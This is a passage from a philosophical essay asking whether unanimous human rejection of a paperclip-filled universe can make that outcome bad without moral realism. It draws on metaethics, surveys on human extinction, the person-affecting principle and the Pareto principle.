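# Whether an outcome nobody would choose can be called bad without moral realism

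## The argument and the terms it needs

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. A central dispute in the field is over moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. People who reject moral realism still want things, and on a few matters they seem to want exactly what everyone else wants. According to one argument based on this agreement, the fact that nobody would choose a universe of nothing but paperclips is enough to make such a universe bad, whether or not any moral facts hold independently of what people want.

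The argument answers a dilemma from a post on an internet forum where many readers expect artificial intelligence to destroy humanity. *The AGI Optimist's Dilemma* argues that there is little to worry about, whether or not human existence and welfare have objective moral worth. If they don't, the universe is no better or worse for having humans in it, and it makes little difference whether its matter ends up as flourishing people, suffering chickens or metal paperclips. If they do, a machine far more intelligent than any human would work that out and leave us alone.

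The second half of the dilemma depends on how machines would behave, and it requires more than moral realism. The mathematician Häggström (2021) points out in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to learn the moral truth, and that knowing it would have to compel the agent to act on it. Only the first half bears on anti-realism. It infers "no worth" from "no objective worth", which follows only if objective worth is the only kind.

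One reader of *The AGI Optimist's Dilemma* replied that our survival need not be "objectively" important to be important to us. That seems a fair answer to the advice not to worry, at least for anyone who thinks that caring about something is reason enough to worry about it. But the post had already granted that everyone cares, including its author. It denied that the universe would be any worse if we did not survive. The argument from unanimity is an attempt to supply the missing step from "important to us" to "worse".

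### The paperclips and Fred

Writers on AI risk usually credit the paperclip example to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the version that Häggström describes, programmers give an AI the goal of maximising paperclip production, the AI becomes superintelligent, and it turns the whole world, including every human, into a heap of paperclips. Only the end state matters for the argument about badness, and in that state all matter in the universe is paperclips and no conscious being is left. Joe Carlsmith observes in *Being nicer than Clippy* that the example uses something as abstract as paperclips to stop an audience from sympathising with the agent's preferences. The agent, usually called Clippy, wants only paperclips and would still want only paperclips after full information and any amount of reflection.

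Most people who have ever lived never considered the paperclip universe, so in what sense do they reject it? *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) offers a helpful example in Fred, a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence. He may have no idea "what a paperclip is, or what a solar system is", but he still would not want anyone to build an AI that covered the solar system with paperclips.

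Yudkowsky starts with an easier case than the paperclip one. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a plain sense, Fred wants box B, and a single false belief keeps him from asking for it. In the paperclip case, Fred lacks the relevant concepts. His existing wishes still apply to the outcome, presumably because anything he might care about, such as his own life or his children's, would be gone.

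Fred could not say what a good AI should look like. That would take him years of education, and different possible versions of him would probably design different machines. So the case suggests that people can agree to reject an outcome long before they agree on what to choose instead. The argument needs only the rejection, and this must concern what people *would* refuse if given the choice, since almost nobody has actually been asked.

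Fred's story gives the argument no further support. Yudkowsky wanted to know what an AI should aim at, and he proposed coherent extrapolated volition, a procedure for working out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. He does not claim in the story that Fred's aversion makes the outcome bad.

### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

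1. Nobody in the relevant group would choose the paperclip universe; every member would reject it. This is the unanimity premise.
2. If every member of the group would reject an outcome, their rejection makes that outcome bad. This is the grounding premise.
3. Neither of these claims relies on stance-independent moral facts, that is, facts that hold whatever anyone, actual or idealised, thinks or wants.
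4. So the paperclip universe is bad, even if moral realism is false.

Step 1 is a psychological claim that could turn out to be false. It also doesn't specify who belongs to the group. If the group includes Clippy, somebody would choose the paperclips, and the argument fails at step 1.

The important word in step 2 is "makes". In the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry "Moral Anti-Realism", Richard Joyce contrasts two facts about a diamond, that it consists of carbon and that it is worth $1000. If everyone believed the diamond was not carbon, everyone would be wrong, so universal belief is at best evidence of what it is made of. But if everyone thought it was worth more, it would be worth more, because its price depends on how people value it. According to the grounding premise, badness is like the price in this respect.

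Somebody might prefer the weaker claim that unanimous rejection is a good sign that an outcome is bad. Anyone who makes that claim has to say what the rejection is a sign of. A realist can say it is a sign of a moral fact. An anti-realist must find some other standard for it to indicate, and that standard, not the unanimity, then explains why the outcome is bad. So the anti-realist version of the argument needs the stronger claim that unanimous rejection makes an outcome bad.

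Step 3 needs closer scrutiny than the unanimity premise, which only concerns what people want. One possible answer to why universal rejection makes an outcome bad is that it simply does, and would do so even if everybody believed otherwise. That answer turns the grounding premise into a stance-independent moral principle, so the argument assumes the realism it was meant to do without. Joyce gives a parallel case. A person may hold that different castes have different duties and, when asked why, reply that this is just the way the universe objectively is. The duties vary from group to group, but the source of the variation is still objective. Similarly, badness could depend on preferences because of a principle that does not itself depend on anyone's preferences.

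A defender of the argument therefore needs another account of step 2. The step might be a statement of what "bad" means, an expression of a commitment that the speaker holds and invites others to share, or a claim that rests on further attitudes of the same people. These accounts involve different theories of moral language and moral truth, and the argument looks rather different under each.

### Realism and the views opposed to it

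Moral anti-realism is the denial of moral realism. An anti-realist can hold either that there are no moral truths or that moral truths exist but depend on attitudes.

Several theories take the second course. The simplest is a form of subjectivism on which someone who says "stealing is wrong" is reporting their own disapproval of stealing. Relativists hold that a moral claim is true or false only relative to some person or group, so the same sentence can be true when one speaker says it and false when another does. Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever a suitable procedure, such as reasoning or agreement, would produce.

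Expressivists and error theorists give up moral truths of the ordinary kind. For an expressivist, calling stealing wrong expresses an attitude towards it and does not describe it. In A. J. Ayer's early version, saying "stealing money is wrong" is much like saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. An error theorist holds that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts but always fail, because there are no moral facts to state. This view is usually compared to an atheist's view of claims about God.

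The argument fits best with attitude-dependent theories, which allow that attitudes can make a moral claim true. An expressivist can call the paperclip universe bad with complete conviction but will not read step 2 as an account of what badness consists in. An error theorist can accept step 1 but will reject step 2.

The caste example shows that a relativist can be a realist. Joyce contrasts relativism with absolutism, the view that moral claims are true without reference to any particular person or group, and treats objectivity as a separate question. So someone can also hold that moral truths depend on attitudes but are not relative to anybody. The argument from unanimity is meant to support this combination. If everyone rejects an outcome, there seems to be no group for whom it is fine, and so, one might hope, no need to add "for us" to the word "bad".

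Philosophers disagree about whether attitude-dependent views count as anti-realist, and the disagreement affects what the argument can claim to show. On the traditional usage, which Joyce follows, realism includes a claim of objectivity, so a theory that identifies goodness with whatever a person approves of is anti-realist. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005, revised July 2026), defines realism more broadly, as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of the claims are true. Only some accounts, he notes, add that the facts must be independent of human thought and practice. He lists non-cognitivists (the family that includes expressivists) and error theorists as realism's opponents. He also mentions, as something a realist might defend, the idea that value is whatever satisfies the desires we desire to have, which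 is very similar to the theory that Joyce, in the same encyclopedia, classes as anti-realist.

By the looser definition, anyone who accepts the grounding premise as a true report of what makes things bad is already a moral realist, so "bad without moral realism" is close to a contradiction. By the stricter definition, the same person is an anti-realist and the argument could succeed. The choice of definition doesn't change anything about the paperclip example. A distinction that Joyce takes from Gideon Rosen helps to separate the two definitions. *Minimal* realism is the view that some moral claims are true, and *robust* realism adds that the facts are objective. The argument tries to do without robust realism, which is the sense of "moral realism" this discussion began with and the sense in which the question is worth asking.

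Some philosophers leave the independence clause out because it is hard to state. An earlier edition of Joyce's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry used "mind-independence" to separate realism from anti-realism, but much of morality depends on minds in ways that no realist would deny. For example, whether an act is cruel depends on the agent's intentions and on the pain it causes. A realist who thinks that pleasure is the only good will call the paperclip universe bad because it contains no minds to feel pleasure, but will deny that the badness depends on what anyone thinks *about* pleasure or its absence. "Stance-independence" describes that denial better than "mind-independence" does.

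Quasi-realists start from expressivism and try to justify talking about moral truth, knowledge and even objectivity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism*, quasi-realists would be realists if such talk were sufficient for realism, but unlike realists, they deny that moral facts explain anything. A person's willingness to say "it is true that the paperclip universe is bad" is therefore a poor guide to which theory they hold.

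The best available count of professional opinion is the 2020 PhilPapers survey. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that they invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly faculty in English-speaking countries together with people elsewhere who publish in English, and that 1,785 of them (23%) completed it. The PhilPapers' *Survey Results* page gives 62% accepting or leaning towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism, among the 1,719 who answered that question. A finer question, with 1,024 answers, produced this spread:

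| Position | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 31.6% |
| Non-naturalism | 26.6% |
| Constructivism | 20.8% |
| Expressivism | 10.6% |
| Error theory | 5.3% |
| Other | 17.9% |

Respondents could endorse more than one answer, so the column adds up to more than 100%. Naturalist realists think moral facts are natural facts that fit within a scientific picture of the world, while non-naturalists think they are another kind of fact.

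The two-way question didn't define its labels, so the answers depend on where respondents place attitude-dependent views, which is disputed. Counting only people who endorsed a single answer, constructivism, expressivism and error theory together received about 30%, compared with just under 26% for anti-realism on the two-way question. Different sets of people answered the two questions, so a gap this small proves little, but it is what we would expect if some constructivists call themselves realists.

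These figures don't establish who is right. Bourget and Chalmers warn of selection bias among respondents, and they decline to claim that philosophers' views are a guide to philosophical truth. The figures do show that the argument is addressed to a minority position among philosophers, though not a fringe one.

### Four things "bad" might mean

Steps 2 and 4 both use the word "bad", which so far has no definition. Much of the argument's strength depends on how it is defined.

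On the thinnest reading, calling an outcome bad means that everyone in the group disprefers it. The paperclip universe is then bad if the unanimity premise is true, and the grounding premise is a tautology. Even an error theorist can accept this conclusion, as can a believer in the original dilemma, who granted from the start that everyone cares. The argument succeeds because its conclusion restates the unanimity premise.

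An outcome can also be bad *for* someone, by making their life go worse. This is different from being unwanted, because Fred gets the box he asked for and is still worse off than he would have been with the diamond. The paperclip universe is bad for the people the machine kills. But suppose all conscious life had died out peacefully, after long and happy lives, before the machine started. It is then hard to name anyone for whom the paperclips are bad. Many people would still prefer a future with living people in it, so this second reading misses part of what the example is meant to show.

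It also doesn't automatically avoid stance-independent values. Slightly over half of respondents to the PhilPapers survey's question about well-being favoured objective-list theories, according to which certain things are good for a person whether or not the person wants them.

On a third reading, an outcome is bad relative to a group if it is bad by that group's standards or preferences. Häggström reads evaluative words in roughly this way when he discusses an AI whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. For that AI, "negative utility" means winning fewer games, so the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is false. On the same reading, the paperclip universe is bad relative to humans and good relative to Clippy, and both verdicts can be true, just as the same object can be "on my left" and "on your right".

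The argument works fairly easily here, since a group's unanimous rejection of an outcome is about as good a basis as there could be for calling it bad by the group's own preferences. The objection is that being bad in this sense is too little. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon suggested that people who warn of AI catastrophe without believing in moral realism ought to say that it is a risk "in my ethics", perhaps a benefit in yours, and that the two sides cannot even discuss which view is better. Häggström calls this a straw man, and says that he is highly sceptical of moral realism and debates ethical positions almost daily. Such debates surely do go on, but this does not settle Müller and Cannon's complaint, which is about whether a participant who shared none of the others' attitudes could be *mistaken*.

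A defender of the argument could hold that group-relative badness is enough, because everyone who uses the word "bad" belongs to the group and need not care about Clippy's opinion. That position is respectable, but anyone who takes it concedes the claim in the dilemma that the universe as such is no worse.

To deny *that*, the argument needs the fourth kind of badness, which is being bad, full stop, and not relative to any person or group. If the paperclip universe is bad in this sense, then Clippy is mistaken in ranking it first. Nearly every part of the argument is open to dispute at this point. A realist will say that only a stance-independent fact could make Clippy mistaken, and an error theorist will agree but add that there are no such facts.

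The defender's best example is probably Joyce's diamond. Its price depends entirely on what people think it is worth, yet a visitor who finds diamonds ugly and declares this one worthless is wrong about its price. So a fact can depend on attitudes and still hold for someone who doesn't share them. The obvious objection is that a price is always a price in some market, and the visitor may come from another one. Unanimity is supposed to answer this objection by leaving no other market for the visitor to come from, but whether it can depends on who is included in "nobody".

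## Who "nobody" includes, and whether nobody would choose it

Clippy would choose the paperclip universe, and no amount of information or reflection would change its mind. So if "nobody" covers every possible agent, the unanimity premise is false. In the diamond comparison, Clippy is not one of the buyers whose preferences set the price.

The problem isn't limited to paperclips, because for almost any outcome, we can imagine an agent that wants it. *Response to nostalgebraist*, a blog post by a self-described moral anti-realist, claims that nothing in the universe would be good if "good" meant whatever motivates all intelligent beings on reflection. By the same reasoning, nothing would be bad if a bad outcome had to repel every possible mind.

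One way to exclude Clippy is to count only agents that actually exist. That works today, since nobody has built a Clippy. But the paperclip universe would presumably come about only if somebody did, and unanimity would end on the day the machine started. The outcome would stop being bad just when it became likely, which can't be what a defender of the argument has in mind. (Counting Clippy and then outvoting it is a different strategy, which replaces unanimity with a sum of preferences.)

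### Drawing the boundary

The simplest restriction is to humans. "No human would choose the paperclip universe" is a claim about psychology, and we can test it without first settling any moral question. But suppose every human would reject sharing the galaxy with another civilisation, whose billions of members all want to live in it. If rejection by all humans is enough to make an outcome bad, then sharing the galaxy is bad, whatever the other civilisation wants. Few people would accept that, so anyone who restricts "nobody" to humans needs to explain why unanimity among humans makes an outcome bad when unanimity among machines like Clippy would not.

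To answer that human interests matter and Clippy's don't is to make a moral judgment, and the argument was supposed to deliver moral judgments without presupposing any. I think it is more consistent to answer that humans are simply the ones having this conversation. *Response to nostalgebraist*, which argues from an anti-realist position, takes roughly this line. It uses "good" for a cluster of things that probably includes friendship, beauty, justice and the elimination of suffering, and says that the choice of these examples has everything to do with the writer being a human who is talking to other humans.

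 It buys only badness relative to a group, though, which Clippy has no reason to dispute.

A second candidate for the group is all beings with morally relevant interests. This boundary treats the other civilisation better and includes animals. A defender could exclude Clippy by saying that it isn't conscious, so nothing can go well or badly for it and its "wants" don't count. But the description of Clippy leaves open whether it is conscious. A conscious Clippy might take great joy in each new paperclip and gladly turn itself into the last few, since the finished universe contains no minds. Its interests would then seem as real as anyone's.

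The phrase "morally relevant" causes a deeper difficulty. If a stance-independent fact determines which interests are relevant, the argument has assumed realism. If attitudes determine it, we have to ask whose, and we can't consult the group's attitudes before we know who belongs to the group. A defender can break the circle by starting with the people in the conversation and asking whom they would count. Most of them would probably leave out an unconscious machine. The verdict on the paperclips is then again relative to these people's attitudes.

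The narrowest option is to say that nobody who shares our concerns would choose the paperclips. This excludes Clippy without any theory of consciousness, but it makes the premise almost impossible to refute. If a human sincerely asked for the paperclip universe, we would conclude that this person didn't share our concerns. The premise is therefore little evidence of how much people agree.

Sociopaths are human, but they don't share our concerns on the matters most people care about most. *Response to nostalgebraist* offers them as near-proof that a highly capable agent can lack any innate feeling of friendship or compassion. Including them probably doesn't weaken the argument. A sadist needs somebody to hurt, and a person who cares only about money or status would lose both. The human version of the premise therefore doesn't require people to value the same things. They can reject the paperclips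 for different and even opposite reasons, which makes the premise more plausible than if it depended on a shared morality.

Restricting "nobody" to humans gives the version of the claim that is most plausibly a real discovery about what people want, though it can't explain by itself why only humans count. It is also the version that one human who would choose the outcome could refute.

### Humans who might choose it

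Some people do call for the end of humanity. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement of 1991 as one of numerous groups that have openly described human extinction as a positive outcome. The paper also sketches a future in which such wishes become common. Some people want to punish humanity for past genocides or environmental harm, while others want to end human suffering, make a fresh start with AI in our place, or feel powerful. The scenario is speculative, but most of these motives already have real defenders, and what those defenders would choose depends on the alternatives.

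Anti-natalism, whose best-known defender is the philosopher David Benatar, is the view that bringing new people into existence is wrong, or at least regrettable. A familiar argument for it rests on an asymmetry: the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. An empty world would then have an advantage over ours and no corresponding drawback. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) cites Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been* in connection with theories on which extinction is bad only insofar as it causes widespread suffering.

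Negative utilitarians hold that minimising suffering is what matters morally. Philosophers usually credit R. N. Smart with the standard objection, in which somebody has a weapon that could destroy all life instantly and painlessly. No one would suffer afterwards, so a negative utilitarian seems obliged to use it. This conclusion is meant to make the theory look absurd, but a person can accept it, and would then have a reason to choose the paperclip universe over the world as it is.

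Strict negative utilitarians have no reason to choose paperclips over an empty universe. Neither contains suffering, so their theory counts the two as equally good. A universe of uninterrupted happiness contains no suffering either, so they would also be indifferent between that universe and the paperclips. They would neither choose the paperclips nor reject them. The unanimity premise is that every member of the group rejects the paperclips, so it fails if the group includes a strict negative utilitarian.

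People who want AI to succeed humanity have a different aim. David A. Price calls them "cheerful apocalyptics" in a Wall Street Journal essay that Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* discusses. An extract in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* describes their position as niche in the AI world, though with influential believers. Google cofounder Larry Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense", according to Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*.

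Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, explained his version in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks succession is inevitable for four reasons: no government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. This argument only predicts succession, but Sutton also encourages people to think positively about it. He says that from "the point of view of the universe", the arrival of designed minds is one of four great stages, after dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life.

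Sutton is enthusiastic about entities that are intelligent and can design other intelligent entities. A heap of paperclips isn't intelligent and can't design anything. He also told Patel that some kinds of succession would be bad, and that change should be voluntary. His claim that there is no consensus about how the world should be run doesn't count against the unanimity premise, since people who disagree about everything they want can still all reject the same outcome.

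The same holds for the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, who organises a symposium called "Worthy Successor" (the Center for Genetics and Society carries a report of one gathering). He proposes that advanced AI should aim for an intelligence so powerful and wise that we would "gladly prefer" it to determine the future of life. Clippy would not meet the standard that the word "worthy" sets. People at such events also disagree about succession. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) opens with Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, telling a Worthy Successor symposium that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing.

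Radical environmentalists belong to neither camp. The critic Adam Kirsch sees their views converging with those of transhumanists in a "revolt against humanity", according to The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*. But someone who wants humans gone for the sake of forests and oceans has an especially strong reason to reject an outcome in which all matter is paperclips.

The opinion that the paperclips would be no great loss does appear in online discussions of AI risk, though it seems to be rare. One person who held it agreed that a universe full of diverse conscious beings having fun would be better than one full of paperclips, and insisted that being happy with either of two outcomes is different from having no preference between them. The same person thought paperclips would be better than mere extinction. This is a disagreement about *how* bad the paperclips are, or about whether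 "bad" is the right word for a second-best result, and not a wish for paperclips when something better is available.

The people discussed so far prefer either an empty universe to one with suffering in it, or successors with minds to continued human rule. Neither group wants paperclips for their own sake, and only someone who did would contradict the premise whatever the alternatives were. It is hard to find anyone who has sincerely professed such a preference. The nearest case may be someone who cared only about increasing an abstract quantity, such as entropy, and would accept paperclips if they happened to increase it.

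A defender can use this result by specifying the alternative. Hardly anybody would choose the paperclips over a future full of happy minds, and the negative utilitarian is at worst indifferent. But picking an alternative that makes unanimity easier to secure seems to reduce what unanimity shows. If the alternative is a splendid future, unanimous rejection shows only that the paperclips are worse than something splendid. So is a pleasant but slightly dull future, which nobody would call bad. If the alternative is the world as it is, unanimous rejection would show much more, but the people who accept Smart's conclusion would dissent.

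Some of these dissenters might change their minds if they thought harder, and some people in the majority might come to agree with the dissenters. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* examines why the idea of succession could spread whether or not it is true. That is a reason not to treat the idea's popularity at any given time as a sign of what people would think on reflection.

### What surveys have found

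Researchers have asked the public about human extinction, though apparently not about paperclips. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) asked 183 American adults whether human extinction would be bad or not bad. Of these, 143 (78%) said it would be bad and 40 said it would not. The average rating was 5.61 on a scale from 1 ("definitely not bad") to 7 ("definitely bad").

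In a 2024 survey, Coleman and colleagues asked people to judge humanity dying out within the next century, "such that no human being will ever live anymore", and gave them three options instead of two. They put a similar question to an earlier American sample and to a Chinese one.

| Sample | Bad | Good | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, July 2022 (185 people) | 68.6% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
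| China, February 2023 (143 people) | 69.9% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| United States, March 2024 (251 people) | 66.1% | 6.8% | 27.1% |

In total, about 42 of the 579 participants, or roughly 7%, called extinction good. The samples were fairly small and came from online panels, so the percentage is only a rough guide to opinion in either country. Still, if even roughly 7% of American adults share this view, that is millions of people. About a quarter of participants chose the middle option, and their answers count against the claim that everybody rejects extinction, even if none of them would cause it.

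Probably only some of this dissent would carry over to the paperclip universe. The question in the 2024 survey was about a world without humans, which could still have whales, forests or intelligent machines. A participant who called extinction good because it would spare other species would not have that reason to welcome the paperclips. Coleman and colleagues also found that people had different extinctions in mind. Most assumed a catastrophe that caused great suffering and killed everyone, but they split about equally over whether it would be sudden or gradual.

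Calling an outcome bad is also different from being unwilling to choose it. Anyone persuaded by *The AGI Optimist's Dilemma* could tick "neither good nor bad" and still strongly want to survive. When Schubert and colleagues asked how strongly people felt that human extinction needs to be prevented, the average was 6.01 out of 7, a little higher than the average for badness. The two scales had different labels, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the surveys may understate how many people would refuse extinction if offered it.

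Another experiment by Schubert and colleagues comes closer to asking people to choose. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills everyone. The comparison was adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose three outcomes were peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills 100%. In the British sample, 213 of 257 people (83%) ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst. In an American sample, 144 of 164 (88%) did, but only 65 of 99 University of Oxford students (66%) did.

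The other participants did not necessarily favour extinction. Some might have put the 80% catastrophe last because they expected the survivors to live miserably, and others may have misread the task. The researchers gave the same ranking task to 31 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, and three of them also departed from the expected order. It seems unlikely that those three favoured extinction, so some of the apparent dissent in the larger samples is probably noise, although noise can hardly account for the dissent of a third of the Oxford students.

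Recent polls about AI are less useful here because they mostly measure worry or support for policies. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports that 69% of 1,509 American adults were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans, while 25% were not concerned at all. The question doesn't separate unconcerned people who would welcome the outcome from those who don't expect it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reports on a poll of 2,000 American adults conducted for it in September and October 2025. In that poll, 64% wanted an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI until it was proven safe, and human extinction was among the most widely supported reasons against developing it. The remaining 36% may have opposed a pause for reasons other than welcoming extinction.

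The surveys therefore support a large majority but not a consensus. The argument needs complete agreement because it relies on the common will, meaning what *all* members of the group prefer or reject. If anyone is fine with the outcome, the common will does not reject it. A defender who settles for 93% has to explain why the other 7% are mistaken and not merely outnumbered. If the explanation is that their preferences are perverse, the defender is again using a moral judgment to decide who counts.

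### When nobody is left to object

Suppose the human dissenters turn out to be confused and everyone alive would reject the paperclip universe. It would still contain nobody who rejects it, because they would all be gone by the time it existed. That looks like a problem if badness depends on attitudes the way a diamond's price does, since a diamond has no price in a universe without buyers.

The natural reply is that the relevant attitudes belong to the people judging the outcome, who needn't exist when it happens. We can measure a mountain on Mars in kilometres although nobody on Mars uses them. Similarly, people can judge a future without people by the attitudes they have now. This explains how "that would be bad" can be true today of a time when nobody exists. It is less help to someone who wants the outcome to be bad regardless of anyone's attitudes. The mountain would be just as high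 if everyone forgot what a kilometre was, but it is disputed whether anything would still be bad if all the attitudes were gone.

A well-known principle would also block the argument, even if everyone agreed about the paperclips. On this principle, one outcome can't be worse than another unless it is worse *for* someone. Such views are called person-affecting, and Parfit and Larry Temkin are among the principle's best-known critics. The principle is appealing because it is hard to see who could complain about an outcome that harms nobody. But if all conscious life dies out peacefully before the machine starts, the principle seems to imply that the paperclips are no worse than a future full of happy people, since those people never exist and so can't miss anything.

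Critics of the principle often use cases in which a choice affects who will be born. Suppose one policy uses up natural resources and another conserves them, and within two centuries entirely different people would be born under each. People born under the wasteful policy have lives worth living, but worse than the lives others would have had under the alternative. They can't say that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. If the wasteful outcome is still worse, it is worse without being worse for anyone in particular, and the principle is false.

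Parfit's judgment about the three catastrophes supports the same conclusion. According to Schubert and colleagues, he thought the difference between the death of nearly everyone and the death of everyone was greater than the difference between peace and the death of nearly everyone. The number of additional deaths can't explain this, so on his view extinction must be so bad mostly because the future is lost. He expected most people to disagree, and only 23% of the British participants who gave the expected ranking shared his judgment. When the researchers added that survival would lead to a very long and very good future, the proportion rose to 77%.

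Ordinary opinion doesn't clearly favour either side. Schubert and colleagues asked their American participants whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to the midpoint. People who thought it does get better were somewhat more likely to find extinction bad (a correlation of 0.22). In another version of the ranking task, the catastrophe made people unable to have children but killed nobody, and 208 of 252 British participants still ranked the version that affected everyone as worst. This result doesn't cleanly test the person-affecting principle, because infertility can be a serious loss to people already alive. Coleman and colleagues report that participants thought a painful extinction was worse than a painless one but tended to consider both bad.

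A defender of the argument from unanimity doesn't have to reject the principle, because living people have preferences about times when they will no longer exist. Parents want their children to do well after the parents are dead, and people write wills. When participants in research by Coleman and colleagues explained why extinction would be bad, they strongly supported two reasons of this kind, the loss of all human progress and our duty to protect future generations. If frustrating someone's preferences about the future makes things worse for that person, then the paperclip universe is worse for everyone who ever wanted humanity to continue, even if they all died peacefully.

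Whether it *is* such a way is controversial. Suppose you hope that a distant star has planets, and it does, but you never find out. It would be strange to say that your life has gone better as a result. Wishes about what happens after our deaths may be like this. But a person who spends forty years compiling a dictionary that burns the day after their funeral seems to have lost something, although it is hard to say when the loss occurs. One answer is that the fire makes it true that the work was futile all along. On this account, the preferences that matter are those connected to what a person did in life, and many people have no project that depends on the state of the universe in a billion years.

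The defender could instead hold that an outcome is bad if everybody rejects it, whether or not it is worse for any of them. That fits the grounding premise, which mentions rejection, not harm. But it means denying the person-affecting principle outright, and anyone who finds that principle compelling will want to know why an attitude should make a harmless outcome worse.

Appealing to preferences about the time after death also makes the group larger. If the wishes of people alive today will still count after they die, the wishes of people already dead should presumably count now. *Response to nostalgebraist* expresses confidence that ancestors "all the way back to the Pleistocene" would agree that a future of AIs without anything like friendship or compassion would be bad. Perhaps nearly all of them would. But the premise would then have to hold for everyone who has ever lived, including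 people who longed for the end of the world, even if most of them hoped that something better than a world of paperclips would follow.

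## From unanimous preference to a ranking of outcomes

Even if the unanimity premise is true of some group, and the group has a good reason for leaving Clippy out, the argument still has to get from "each of us rejects it" to "it is worse". Economists call this step the Pareto principle, after Vilfredo Pareto. It is a standard assumption in social choice theory, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, studies how a group can reach coherent preferences or judgments from those of its members.

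To state the principle exactly, let N be a group whose members each rank the possible outcomes. Write x ≻ᵢ y when member i strictly prefers x to y, and x ≻ y, without the subscript, when x is better than y overall. The weak Pareto principle is then:

If x ≻ᵢ y for every i in N, then x ≻ y.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, also splits a strong version of the principle into two parts. If everyone is indifferent between two outcomes, the outcomes are equally good. If nobody prefers outcome y to outcome x and at least one person strictly prefers x, then x is better. The strict negative utilitarian is indifferent between the paperclips and a universe of uninterrupted happiness, so the weak principle doesn't apply, but under the strong one the happy universe is still better. A defender who adopts the strong version can therefore allow for people who are indifferent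 between the two, though not for people who would choose the paperclips.

Much of the Pareto principle's appeal comes from how little information it needs. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins attacked the older practice of adding up people's happiness. As Econlib, an online economics library, summarises his case, any number for a person's utility depends on an arbitrary choice of units, and people differ in how keenly they feel things, so strict comparisons between people are impossible. This objection doesn't apply to the Pareto principle, because we can check whether everybody prefers x to y by looking at each person's ranking separately. We never have to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, because nobody loses.

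### Three people and Clippy

Suppose three people each rate a flourishing future 10 and the paperclip universe 0. The higher number means only that the person prefers that outcome. All three prefer flourishing, so it ranks higher by the Pareto principle. This ranking doesn't depend on the scales they use. If one person's 10 became a 1 or a 1,000, that person would still prefer flourishing, and flourishing would still have the higher total.

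If we add Clippy, which gives flourishing 0 and paperclips 10, the preferences are no longer unanimous, so the principle doesn't rank the outcomes. It doesn't follow that the outcomes are equally good, or that a three-to-one majority is enough to rank them.

The obvious remedy is to add the numbers up, but then the result depends on the scale we chose for Clippy.

| Who counts | Total for flourishing | Total for paperclips |
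|---|---|---|
| The three people | 30 | 0 |
| The three people and Clippy, scaled 0 to 10 | 30 | 10 |
| The three people and Clippy, scaled 0 to 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The three people and Clippy, scaled 0 to 100 | 30 | 100 |

Above 30, the verdict reverses. Clippy has the same preferences in every row that includes it, so we can't use those preferences to determine which row is right.

Economists can work out an agent's utilities from its choices between gambles, using a method that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern devised. Suppose Clippy is indifferent between a universe half full of paperclips and a coin toss that yields either the flourishing future or the full paperclip universe. Then the half-full universe must lie halfway up Clippy's scale, at 5 if the scale runs from 0 to 10 and at 500 if it runs from 0 to 1,000. So we can learn from Clippy's gambles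 where an outcome lies between the top and bottom of its scale, but not how long that scale is compared with anyone else's. Technically, the utilities are unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which means that we can multiply all of an agent's numbers by the same positive constant, and add another constant, without misdescribing any of its choices.

We could decide to score every agent's preferences from 0 to 10, which would give the humans' side 30 points and Clippy's 10. But this treats each agent's strongest preference as equally important, which is a substantive judgment about value that none of the four agents' preferences supplied. It also makes the result depend on how many agents are on each side, so four Clippies would outscore three people by 40 to 30.

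### What Harsanyi's theorem adds

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi conceded that the Pareto school had discredited the naive idea of social welfare as a sum of intuitively measurable utilities. He then argued that social welfare can still be shown to be a sum of individual utilities, using seemingly much weaker assumptions.

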